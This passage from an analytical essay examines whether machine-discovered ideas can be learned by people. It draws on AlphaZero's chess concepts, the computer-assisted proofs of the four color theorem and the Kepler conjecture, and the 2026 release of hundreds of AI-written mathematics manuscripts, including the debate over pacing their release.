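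The evidence that the players improved is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small given their own counts. The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even if the changes were as evenly spread as those numbers allow, the standard error across concepts would be about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the 7 that would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That still suggests a real improvement, but it is far from conclusive with so few players.

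Matching AlphaZero's moves is also a questionable measure of understanding. A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, argues that a grandmaster who misses a move may lack the calculation behind it rather than the concept. A player could also find the right move for a different reason. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) adds that an engine's evaluation often has limited practical value for people, because realising the advantage requires a precise sequence of further moves. In the queen sacrifice, for example, a player who chose the bishop move and then misjudged the follow-up might do worse than one who played the natural move.

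It's reasonable to believe that elite players can learn something from an hour with AlphaZero's analysis, but less certain that they learned these particular concepts. The players had an hour for 12 puzzles, or five minutes each, and couldn't ask why their own moves were worse, so the lack of improvement on five concepts isn't evidence of a limit on what people can learn. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future participants play their moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, and expect that more time could produce deeper insights.

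### What players learned from AlphaZero's games

By the time of this study, players had been learning from AlphaZero for years without special access to its network. In 2017 it heavily defeated Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, in a 100-game match. DeepMind at first released only ten games and some statistics on openings. According to an article in the magazine New in Chess, the statistics included 27 wins in 50 games with White in the main line of the Spanish, a popular opening. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, used this line as his main defence, and no human opponent had come close to causing him such problems there. The moves published for this line stopped after the seventh, so players had to work out for themselves how AlphaZero had won.

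They soon had better material to study. In 2018 volunteers launched Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero, and in 2019 the book *Game Changer* analysed AlphaZero's recurring themes in detail. *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* (Doknjas, 2022) describes the best-known theme, pushing the pawn on the edge of the board towards the opponent's king to take away squares the king may need. The idea was old, but the new engines rated it much more highly than earlier engines had. From 2019 a sharp new approach to the Grünfeld Defence, an opening where this pawn push is especially troublesome, quickly became popular at the top level.

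Carlsen cited AlphaZero as an inspiration for an outstanding run in 2019, and said that June that he had become "a very different player" as a result. This is good evidence that one exceptional player found the games useful, but the evidence about other players is less direct. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) calls the spread of the pawn push anecdotal. *Diversifying AI* (2023) treats AlphaZero's influence on professional style as established, citing a 2022 paper by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta, but Schut and colleagues cite the same research only for raising preliminary questions. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) reports that top players' moves lose less, by an engine's estimate, than they used to. It also mentions an expert player who learned a huge amount from AlphaZero and similar engines, and thought some rivals had gained nothing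 because they used the engines badly.

The broadest evidence comes from 3.9 million tournament games played between 2015 and 2023. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) found that the share of draws rose from about 24% to 28% after the free chess engine Stockfish adopted a neural network in September 2020. The increase was about as large when the same two players met again with the same colours. Stronger players draw more often, and by this measure players rated 2000 after the change were as strong as players rated 2144 before it. Players rated 1700 gained more, matching earlier players rated 1906. Ratings barely moved, as expected if everyone improved together, because they only compare players with one another.

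Ben-Moshe and Genesove did not observe moves or engine use, and the two periods they compared fall before and after the pandemic, which disrupted tournaments. Players might also draw more often because they have memorized safe openings. Still, the pattern is consistent with many players learning from the new engines, and would be hard to explain if only the elite had benefited. We can learn little from it about AlphaZero's own contribution, since most of these players probably used Stockfish.

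Players adopted the pawn push without anyone extracting a vector. They could see it on the board, already had words for it, and could test it in their next game. An idea like the provoked pawn and the later queen sacrifice is much harder to pick out of a list of moves, because its examples don't look alike. Schut and colleagues argue that people who study AlphaZero's games by hand interpret them using concepts they already have. Their method is most useful for ideas that players would overlook on their own.

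### What a teachability filter discards

Schut and colleagues used the filters to find a few good lessons. The grandmasters had time for only 13, so it hardly matters if the filters also removed some useful concepts. If the same filters served as a learnability requirement, those losses would matter a great deal, because nobody would be allowed to use the removed concepts. Teachability is not a reliable guide to value, since a concept that wins many games may be impossible to convey with a few examples, and a trivial habit may be easy to teach.

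The study did not measure how much the discarded concepts contribute to AlphaZero's strength, and the program continued to use whatever it had learned. Researchers could try suppressing the corresponding directions in the network and measuring how many rating points it loses. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the discarded 97.6% is mostly duplicates and accidents or includes much of what makes AlphaZero superhuman.

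*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) hints that some of the most valuable knowledge may be far from human concepts. In a different network that plays at grandmaster level, the early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack. But they may also just drop information that the network no longer needs once it is close to choosing a move, so the decline doesn't show that people could never learn what those layers do.

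The search and the teaching method also affect which concepts the filter discards. Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that a single sparse vector can represent, and they taught by example alone. A concept that fails under these conditions might pass with a better explanation or a longer course. Anyone who made teachability a condition of use would therefore have to reconsider rejected concepts as teaching improved.

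Schut and colleagues think their approach could work for other AI systems, but they tested it only in chess. They chose chess partly because it is easier to check whether an idea is useful there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. They also taught with puzzles, so they did not have to find words for new concepts, a problem they expect in other fields. A language-model tutor usually avoids both difficulties because it teaches what some people already know. In medicine, researchers would first have to establish that the machine's idea was correct, because a radiologist who learned to agree with a program more often would improve only if the program was right.

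## The four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture: early proofs too long to read

Mathematicians can sometimes prove a result without learning much from the proof, as in two famous cases. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem, that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. People devised both proofs but left so many cases to computers that nobody could read everything. Neither proof is what philosophers call surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check every step.

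### How the four color proof works

Francis Guthrie posed the four color problem in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. The 1976 proof repairs Kempe's approach, which Gonthier (2008) outlines in *Formal Proof*.

Suppose that some maps need five colors, and take the smallest one. We need only consider maps in which three regions meet at every corner. The average number of sides per region is then 6 − 12/F, where F is the number of regions, so at least one region has five sides or fewer. If that region is a triangle, erase one of its sides. The resulting map is smaller, so it can be colored with four colors. The triangle's neighbors use at most three of them, which leaves one for the triangle, so the original map did not need five colors. A square takes slightly more work. For a pentagon, Kempe tried to free a color by swapping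 pairs of colors in two connected patches of the map, but the first swap can stop the second from working.

Appel and Haken replaced the pentagon with a long list of larger groups of regions, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. A list is unavoidable if every candidate for a smallest counterexample contains at least one of its configurations. An unavoidable list of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem.

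To show that a configuration is reducible, a computer checks that every coloring of the ring of regions around it extends to the inside, if necessary after swapping some colors. According to a history of the proof by Wilson, a ring of six regions has 31 essentially different colorings, but a ring of 14, the largest that Appel and Haken needed, has 199,291.

Appel and Haken showed that the list is unavoidable by giving each region a charge of 6 minus its number of sides. The charges always add up to 12. They then moved charge between nearby regions according to 487 fixed rules. This doesn't change the total, so at least one region must end up with a positive charge. Finally, they examined by hand every kind of neighborhood where that can happen, about 10,000 in all, and each time found a configuration from the list nearby. Computers spent some 1,200 hours testing about 2,000 configurations.

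### Fifty years of checking

In 1986 Appel and Haken conceded that few mathematicians had read their papers in any detail. Thomas (1998), in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, quotes their description of what a reader faced: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche.

The part of the proof done by hand was harder to trust than the part done by computer, though critics objected most to the computer. Several groups had written programs to test reducibility and could compare results. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* notes that people could in principle verify unavoidability by hand, but the most thorough attempt Thomas knew of was by a master's student, who got through about 40% of that part in a year. As late as 2009, *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* reported that apparently nobody had independently checked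 all of it.

Thomas and three colleagues also tried to verify the proof, but soon gave up and devised their own. They announced it in *A new proof of the four-colour theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996) and published it in full in 1997. Their proof uses the same basic idea, but with 633 configurations instead of 1,476 and 32 rules instead of 487. Other people verified all of it, including the computer part.

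Gonthier was still not satisfied, because running a program repeatedly cannot reveal the programmer's mistakes. In 2000 he set out to verify some of the 1997 code with the proof assistant Coq. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether the formal description of what the code should do was right. He could settle this only by formalizing the entire theorem, which he finished doing in 2005.

Nobody has yet produced an accepted proof of the four color theorem that people can check by hand. *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes Jensen and Toft's sensible test of whether a competent mathematician could check all the details by hand in, say, two weeks. The 13-page argument in Feghali's *A shorter proof of the Four Colour Theorem* (2024) would presumably pass if it were correct. But Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues wrote in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*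 (October 2026) that all correct proofs use computers, so they evidently do not accept it.

Inoue and colleagues' own proof relies on computers even more heavily. It uses over 8,200 configurations, which no person needs to look at, and its programs group and analyze more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighborhoods. But it proves something stronger: a large map contains many places that one can simplify at the same time, which leads to a much faster method of coloring. They have not formalized the proof, partly because the computation is so large, so for now it has been checked less rigorously than Gonthier's. But they wrote everything except the program runs for people to read and understand. Fifty years later, some mathematicians understand the 1976 method well enough to extend it.

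### The Kepler conjecture

Hales and Ferguson also reduced an infinite problem to a finite one. They divided space into cells around the balls, so they only had to study one ball and its immediate neighbors. Each arrangement of neighbors that might allow a denser packing than the pyramid corresponds to a network of points and lines. One program listed all such networks, and another showed that no real arrangement of balls could match them. A third proved the inequalities that the argument needed. A later version of the argument has nearly a thousand of them.

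The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the Kepler proof. Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that the review dragged on for years until they "became exhausted and quit". They had found no fatal error. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes a review that describes a "strong degree of conviction" that the approach was essentially correct. The journal published the full proof in 2006, although the referees could not certify all of it. It also adopted a policy that referees might not check the computer part of such a proof line by line.

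Hales had meanwhile decided to bypass human referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof, and an international team finished it in August 2014. The work took about 20 work-years and half a million lines of code, and verifying the inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor hours. The team confirmed the theorem, as the referees had expected, but also corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant one in the proof, so the referees had been right not to certify it.

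The team formalized a revised argument, so nobody has verified the 1998 proof itself. They also proved the result about the list of networks in one proof assistant, then translated the statement by hand into another, where they took it as an assumption. Hales calls this step the weakest link. An error in the translation could leave a gap in the proof even if both programs worked perfectly.

The formal proof was also only partly easier for people to follow. The text grew to nearly 600 pages while Hales was preparing it. In 2007 Christian Marchal proposed a better way to divide up space, which helped shorten the text to about 300 pages but required more cases and longer computations. The 1998 proof had used computers as a last resort, whereas the revision used them wherever they could replace tedious human arguments, which is partly why readers had less to learn. Formalization has since become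 much faster. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that an AI formalization of Fermat's last theorem took 11 days.

### Whether an unsurveyed proof gives mathematical knowledge

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) traces the philosophical debate to Thomas Tymoczko, who argued in 1979 that the four color proof had made mathematics partly empirical. Mathematicians had previously known theorems by following proofs, which requires only reasoning, but nobody could follow this one. They believed the theorem because a computer had reported success, and they trusted the computer because experience shows that carefully written programs are reliable. Running the program was therefore a kind of experiment. Detlefsen and Luker agreed that such knowledge is empirical. Tyler Burge later replied that a computer's output can justify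 a belief a priori, meaning without relying on evidence from experience. He held that people may accept what a seemingly rational source presents as true unless they have reason to doubt it.

Burge's view, even if it is right about the kind of justification, gives little guidance on how much to trust a particular program. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a rule from the mathematician Oscar Lanford that very few people could meet: anyone using a computer in a proof must prove the program correct and also understand how the machine rounds numbers and how its operating system works.

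Tymoczko was right that the proof depends on facts about a machine. But the contrast with ordinary proofs is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians also rely on memory and on their colleagues' care. Kempe's proof was wrong even though it was short enough for anyone to survey. Surveyability also depends partly on how long the checking takes. The same essay quotes an early estimate of 3,000 hours to test one configuration with a ring of 14 by hand. At that rate, the 137 such configurations in the 1997 proof would take about 200 working years. A large team could do this, but would probably make more mistakes than the computer.

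Formal proof makes the empirical part much smaller but doesn't remove it. Mathematicians trust a small checker that they have used on many other theorems, instead of a program written for one theorem. The kernel of HOL Light, the main proof assistant in Flyspeck, has just a few hundred lines. Gonthier acknowledges that people establish such a checker's reliability by experience.

### Belief through use

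*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) gave a different account of why people believe theorems. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, who put it in their own words, generalize it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. Each step increases confidence in the proof. A long formal verification is unreadable, so mathematicians can't do any of this with it, and people must believe it blindly or not at all. The paper argued against software verification, but its argument also applies to formal proofs of theorems, and De Millo and Lipton restated it in 2026 in response to AI mathematics.

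The four color theorem went through much of this process. Thomas describes how Louis Kauffman used it to prove a fact about the cross product, a way of multiplying vectors in three dimensions in which the position of the brackets matters. Kauffman showed that, for any two ways of bracketing the same product, one can choose each vector from the unit vectors i, j and k so that both bracketings give the same nonzero answer. For example, (i × j) × i and i × (j × i) both equal j. Mathematicians also used an inequality from the Kepler proof to settle two other open problems about arrangements of balls.

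Formal verification can add to confidence, however, contrary to what De Millo and colleagues argued. Twelve referees read and discussed the Kepler proof for years without settling whether it was complete, and the formal proof largely settled it. Formal verification can also produce ideas that people can learn without reading the code line by line. To formalize the four color theorem, Gonthier replaced drawings of maps with a purely combinatorial structure called a hypermap, and found what he believed was a new definition of when a map can lie flat. Hales then adopted hypermaps for Flyspeck.

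People sometimes believe a proof for social reasons, without having read it. In the blog post *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), Lipton explained that he believed Appel and Haken's proof without first-hand knowledge of it, partly because he knew the people involved. That is a reasonable way to form a belief, but it is closer to trusting a reliable instrument than to understanding a proof.

### Understanding as the aim of proof

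In the 1994 essay already discussed, Thurston argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are means to that end. On this view, the controversy over the four color theorem arose because people wanted to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubt about whether it was.

This underestimates the doubts, which Thomas still reported four years later. But Thurston's interpretation predicts, as the doubts alone do not, that mathematicians would remain dissatisfied after the formal proof, and they did. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) gives the theorem as a leading example of a solved problem that researchers keep returning to, looking for a shorter argument or a deeper reason. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022), the mathematician Efim Zelmanov writes that if a computer certified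 a proof with no visible big ideas, he would probably keep thinking about the problem as if nothing had happened.

*Passages of Proof* objects that how illuminating a proof is is partly relative and subjective. That is true, but some kinds of understanding leave evidence. Specialists can state the strategy of the four color proof, and they can shorten and strengthen the proof. But they still can't explain why a suitable list of configurations exists, except by saying that a computer found one. Explanation has therefore improved, but much less than checking has.

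### What a requirement would have done

If mathematicians had refused to accept the four color theorem without a proof that a person could check in full, they would still be waiting. It isn't clear that waiting would have helped them understand it, since the later proofs all built on Appel and Haken's. Requiring people to understand only the proof's strategy would have caused little delay, at least for specialists. The years of delay over the Kepler proof did lead to a better check, but the referees were asking for certainty that the proof was correct, not for a proof that people could learn.

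After fifty years, nobody knows whether the four color theorem has a proof that a person could read and check in full. *Coloring graphs using topology* quotes Ian Stewart's warning that it is probably naive to expect every provable theorem to have an intellectually satisfying proof.

These histories show that people can keep learning about a result after accepting it before anyone has read its whole proof. They are a poor guide to how often this will happen, because both problems were famous and easy to state, and mathematicians were willing to spend decades on them. Few results will attract 20 work-years of voluntary checking. Both theorems also held up, so neither case shows how much harm would come from building for years on an accepted result that was false.

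The difficulty was also fairly mild. People had designed the arguments and could explain why checking the cases was enough, so readers struggled more with the number of cases than with strange ideas. An AI proof might use concepts that no human author can explain. The two proofs also came 22 years apart, which gave mathematicians far more time for each than they would have if hundreds arrived together.

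## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and the attempt to pace their release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an AI model that it had not released to the public. They contained full or partial solutions to 372 open problems from seventeen branches of mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model on August 28, and by September 21 the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems.

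The results took little effort to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The model solved roughly 9% of the problems OpenAI gave it, based on the total of about 4,000 reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

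Later totals differ slightly. Two weeks after the release, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow mentioned 712 papers, and *OpenAI Says Exponential Time Hypothesis Falls to 377 Math Results* (Hunt, 2026) gave 377 results instead of 372. OpenAI withdrew and revised several manuscripts in the meantime, which may explain the lower paper count. The reason for the five extra results is unclear.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that Lean had checked formal proofs for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). Mathematicians could trust the 162 once they had confirmed that the formal statements matched the claimed results, and could then study the ideas at leisure. For the other 560, somebody had to read the argument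 just to find out whether it was correct.

### What the advisory group could do

OpenAI knew that a release on this scale would be difficult for mathematicians, and in September it approached several of them about setting up an external advisory board. They chose instead to form an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, and invited others to join. Its nine members include the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. They take no payment and publish their recommendations. They offer advice to any AI company whose models may affect mathematics, but have no power over its decisions.

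The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to coordinate the release, and it asked other mathematicians for suggestions. OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice. The company set rules for revising and citing the papers, and published ten summaries of the model's reasoning along with estimates of computing time. It also promised to fund workshops on major AI results and to write future papers more clearly. OpenAI was still looking for a repository run by the mathematical community that would meet the group's guidelines.

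The advice seems to have affected the form of the release more than its pace. OpenAI published everything at once, 15 days after announcing the group. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by any human yet. Waiting longer would not have helped much by itself, because people can't start learning from a proof until they have it.

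### One reader's first month

Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, is also a computer scientist, and had been working on one of the 372 problems, Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, since about 2009. It concerns large systems of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns. The conjecture says that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% of them is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing it would also solve a vast range of problems that researchers believe have no fast solution. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding approximate answers even slightly better than a standard method gives is also NP-hard. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and Lean checked the proof.

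*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages that Moshkovitz sent on the night of the release. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and said it cited irrelevant work and relied on earlier results without explaining why they applied despite known obstacles. She asked OpenAI's public model GPT-6 Astra for a clear statement of what one component did, and it pieced one together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

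The main novelty was a code, which in this field means a redundant way of writing a solution so that a few random checks can show whether it is genuine. It was not among the codes Moshkovitz knew people had tried before. She called it "some alien craziness", but added that there was a lot to learn from the aliens.

*More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how she spent the next few weeks doing almost nothing but studying the proof, with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, and with Astra's help. By October 30 she had given two talks on it to specialists, and on November 4 she gave a three-hour public lecture to nearly 200 people. By then she was calling the new code "Hadamard with a noise test", after a code specialists already knew. She could explain where earlier attempts had got stuck and how the new code avoided the problem. She had also found ingredients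 that might be useful elsewhere, including a trick for bounding a probability. Her lecture did not reach the soundness analysis, which shows that false solutions fail the checks.

This is good evidence that the Unique Games proof was not beyond human understanding. An idea that looked alien on the first night had been named and connected to familiar ideas a month later. But this took several of the world's leading experts, and Aaronson says others were still working on more readable accounts.

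Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that most of the papers, and perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. Fortnow asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Gasarch asks why OpenAI had not done the same. The question is fair, because one more prompt per paper would have taken OpenAI little effort and might have saved readers days.

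*Reading Messy Proofs* (Fortnow, 2026) defends the manuscripts by pointing out that people write bad proofs too. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof by Håstad. When he began to present it, his advisor asked for the intuition instead, and he had none. He did not really understand the result until years later, after he and a colleague had found a different proof. He also says he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs, even after hearing their authors explain them. The main difference in October was quantity, since readers had hundreds of such papers at once, and they also had no human author to explain the idea behind each one.

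### How long the reading would take

As an illustration, suppose that an expert needs four weeks of full-time work to understand one manuscript, and that 100 experts each give a quarter of their time. Understanding all 722 manuscripts would take 722 × 4 = 2,888 expert-weeks. The experts would supply 25 expert-weeks each week, so they would need about 115 weeks, or a little over two years.

Suppose also that a new batch of the same size arrives every 26 weeks. The manuscripts would then require an average of about 111 expert-weeks of reading per week, but the experts can do only 25. When the second batch arrives, 2,238 expert-weeks of reading would remain from the first, and the backlog would grow by the same amount with each further batch. To keep up, the field would need about 444 experts instead of 100, or each manuscript would have to take an expert only four and a half working days.

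The conclusion depends on its assumptions, especially since several manuscripts may address the same problem and an expert may need to read only one of them.

| Manuscripts read per batch | Expert-weeks for each | Weeks to finish the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 722 | 4 | 115.5 |
| 372 (one per problem) | 4 | 59.5 |
| 722 | 1 | 28.9 |
| 372 (one per problem) | 1 | 14.9 |

The experts finish before the next batch arrives only in the last case. Four weeks is clearly too little for the Unique Games proof, which occupied Moshkovitz for most of a month while several colleagues studied it with her. Some other results need less time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how a software developer, Ioannis Tsiokos, used Astra to find a single shape whose copies fill three-dimensional space but only in patterns that never repeat. Tsiokos posted a 61-page AI-written paper on September 16 and said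 he understood only the intuitive geometric argument. Five days later, the mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss posted the core of the proof in eight pages.

The calculation is optimistic in other ways. It treats experts as interchangeable, but a number theorist with a free month can't take over a paper on complexity theory. It also counts a manuscript as finished once one person has understood it, but a field needs more than that before it can build on a result.

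Given this backlog, a learnability requirement would cause delays, and their length would depend on what it restricts. If OpenAI had been required to hold back each manuscript until an expert understood it, the last would have appeared near the end of 2028. A milder rule would let anyone publish, but would restrict what counts as solved. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that people called the problems solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians could check them. He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. The milder rule is sensible for the 560 unformalized manuscripts, but for the others it would mostly delay admitting that a theorem is true.

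### Smaller releases with expert guides

In its next release, on October 26, OpenAI announced three discoveries instead of 372. In mathematics, its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and implies the Kakeya conjecture. In computer science, they had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The physics result concerned the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and ways of completing the Standard Model of particle physics.

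OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" that people still had to turn into scientific understanding. The company asked outside experts to act as shepherds, each organizing a group to study the new results, and the experts advised a different release strategy for each of the three results. The local smoothing proof came out eight days after the model found it, with a Lean version, so mathematicians could take the proof's correctness as settled and spend their time on its ideas.

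The computer science result contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the worst-case time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is more slowly than any exponential in n. The gain is small at realistic sizes. For a million variables, √log n is only about 3.7, so the exponent is still about 270,000, ignoring constant factors. On November 4, Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, mentioned discussions of whether some version could help solve such problems in practice, and predicted that it would never beat the method that existing programs use.

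So within ten days, people were asking what the algorithm was good for. That is promising, but specialists would surely have discussed such a famous result without a shepherd. Shepherding is more likely to make a difference for obscure results, which might otherwise find no readers. It also avoids some duplicated effort, because one group can explain to everyone else what it has worked out. But it doesn't give the experts more time. In the 20 days between the two releases, the 100 experts in the calculation would have read about 18 of the 722 manuscripts. When Aaronson heard about the new results, he compared them to an "endless buffet" that kept coming while people struggled to digest the previous courses.

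The company Physical Superintelligence came closer to making a result learnable before announcing it. Using an internal version of Claude, it proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up a certain class of problems. It told Aaronson several weeks before its announcement in early November and asked him to keep the proof secret. By the time Aaronson wrote about the proof, a few days after the announcement, it had been checked in Lean, other experts had understood it, and four computer scientists had written an exposition that he considered an excellent starting point.

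That seems worth a delay of a few weeks. But while the proof was secret, other researchers could have kept working on a problem the company had already solved. Somebody also has to choose the early readers, and DeMillo and Lipton object strongly to the reported screening of some of OpenAI's manuscripts by hand-picked experts. The method doesn't remove the backlog either, because private readers for 372 results would have to come from the same small pool as public ones.

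### Choosing results by difficulty

A company that wanted to release results at the pace people can absorb them would need to decide which result to release next. Researchers training AI systems face a similar choice when they have many possible practice tasks. One common rule is to estimate the learner's success rate, p, on each task and choose the tasks with the highest p(1 − p).

This value is greatest when the learner succeeds half the time, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It falls to 0.09 when the success rate is either 10% or 90%, and to zero when the learner always fails or always succeeds. This is because the learner improves by comparing attempts that worked with attempts that didn't, and p(1 − p) is the chance that, in two independent attempts, the first succeeds and the second fails. As the learner improves, its success rate on the current tasks rises past one half, their scores fall, and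 the rule moves on to harder ones, so the pace depends on how fast the learner is learning.

This is hard to apply to mathematicians, partly because p is hard to estimate. A program can attempt the same task a hundred times from the same starting point, but Moshkovitz can read the Unique Games proof for the first time only once, and there may be only a handful of people similar enough to stand in for her. It is also unclear what should count as success. As a student, Fortnow fully checked Håstad's proof but couldn't explain it at all, so his p would be 1 for checking and 0 for explaining.

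A research community also has no single p. If half of its members would certainly understand a result and the other half certainly would not, the average success rate is 0.5, so the result gets the highest possible score. But the score for each member is zero, because the result is too easy for half of them and too hard for the rest. A company could score results separately for each field, but a student and a leading expert in the same field may differ this much.

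Even if p were estimated perfectly, the score would ignore how much the result matters. A proof of a famous conjecture that 5% of readers could follow would score 0.0475 and be released after any routine exercise that half of them could do. The developer can also change p by writing clearly or badly, so a company that wanted to withhold a proof could make it unreadable and then point to its low score.

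The rule makes more sense as advice about the order of study than as a condition of release. A seminar organizer might start with a lemma that about half the participants can reconstruct, then use it to prepare them for the main theorem, which can be public the whole time.

### Whether mathematicians owe the manuscripts their attention

DeMillo and Lipton call the October 6 release "industrial pollution". They argued in 1979 that people come to believe theorems through a social process. That process depends on human attention, which is limited. Producing an argument now takes almost no effort, but deciding whether it is worth knowing is as much work as ever. They therefore accuse OpenAI of demanding that mathematicians abandon their own research to do unpaid sorting for a private company.

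They would allow machine proofs, but suggest that a developer pick one interesting theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the result and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so nobody could complain of being shut out. This is similar to Tao's rule that a paper's authors should be able to give an expert-level talk on it. Their proposal would pace results quite effectively, because a company could present only as many as its representatives had learned.

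An advantage of the proposal is that the company that produces a proof would have to explain it. In the Unique Games case, OpenAI produced the proof, but Moshkovitz and her colleagues spent weeks preparing the talk she gave on it. But the same case counts against DeMillo and Lipton's claim that a manuscript's utility is effectively zero if a graduate student can't get a new way of thinking out of it. Few students could have read this manuscript on October 6, yet experts had extracted a new code from it within a month. If OpenAI had waited until its own staff could defend the proof in public, the people best able to understand it would have started later.

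The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release more broadly, writing in its statement, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replies that nobody asked the self-taught mathematician Ramanujan to prove strange new identities either. He considers it untenable to say AI companies should leave open problems alone, because mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve. He also sees no argument that holding back would benefit the public, as opposed to the careers of some mathematicians. He thinks nobody could enforce such a rule once anyone with a subscription can get similar results.

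The Aaronson–Ambainis proof came from a startup using another company's model, and *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the news on November 20 that a mathematician had used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If OpenAI had held back its 372 solutions, others would probably have found many of them before long. This is a strong argument against trying to stop people from solving problems, but a weaker one against rules on presentation, because journals and conferences can refuse unreadable papers no matter who else has the same model. Aaronson wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, and he favors pacing AI progress in general for safety.

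### Who gets credit for explaining

Aaronson's claim that restraint would serve only mathematicians' careers is open to question, because careers affect whether anyone explains a result. The mathematician David Bessis gives an example in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), which he wrote six months before the release. He had already left academia when he announced his best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a talk, and he never wrote down a proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would develop the idea. He now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive for anyone to do so, because mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever reaches a result first and very little to whoever makes it clear.

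OpenAI may have done the same to hundreds of problems at once. The effect could be even stronger, because a mathematician who took up Bessis's remark could still have supplied the first full proof, but a formalized result removes that chance too. According to DeMillo and Lipton, Tao has a similar worry that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones. The Unique Games proof may be an example. On the first night, Moshkovitz still thought there might be another proof, based on a more natural code. People would probably learn more from that proof than from the existing one, but finding it would no longer settle an open problem.

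So far, people have been willing to explain the famous results. DeMillo and Lipton also point out that mathematicians have long honored second proofs, such as the elementary proof of the prime number theorem that Erdős and Selberg found half a century after the first. Bessis never published another of his theorems in a journal, but its language spread, and other people wrote a 700-page book that supplied much of the missing groundwork. The incentive problem is probably worst for results of middling interest, which include most of the 372, and it will take years to see how many of those anyone explains.

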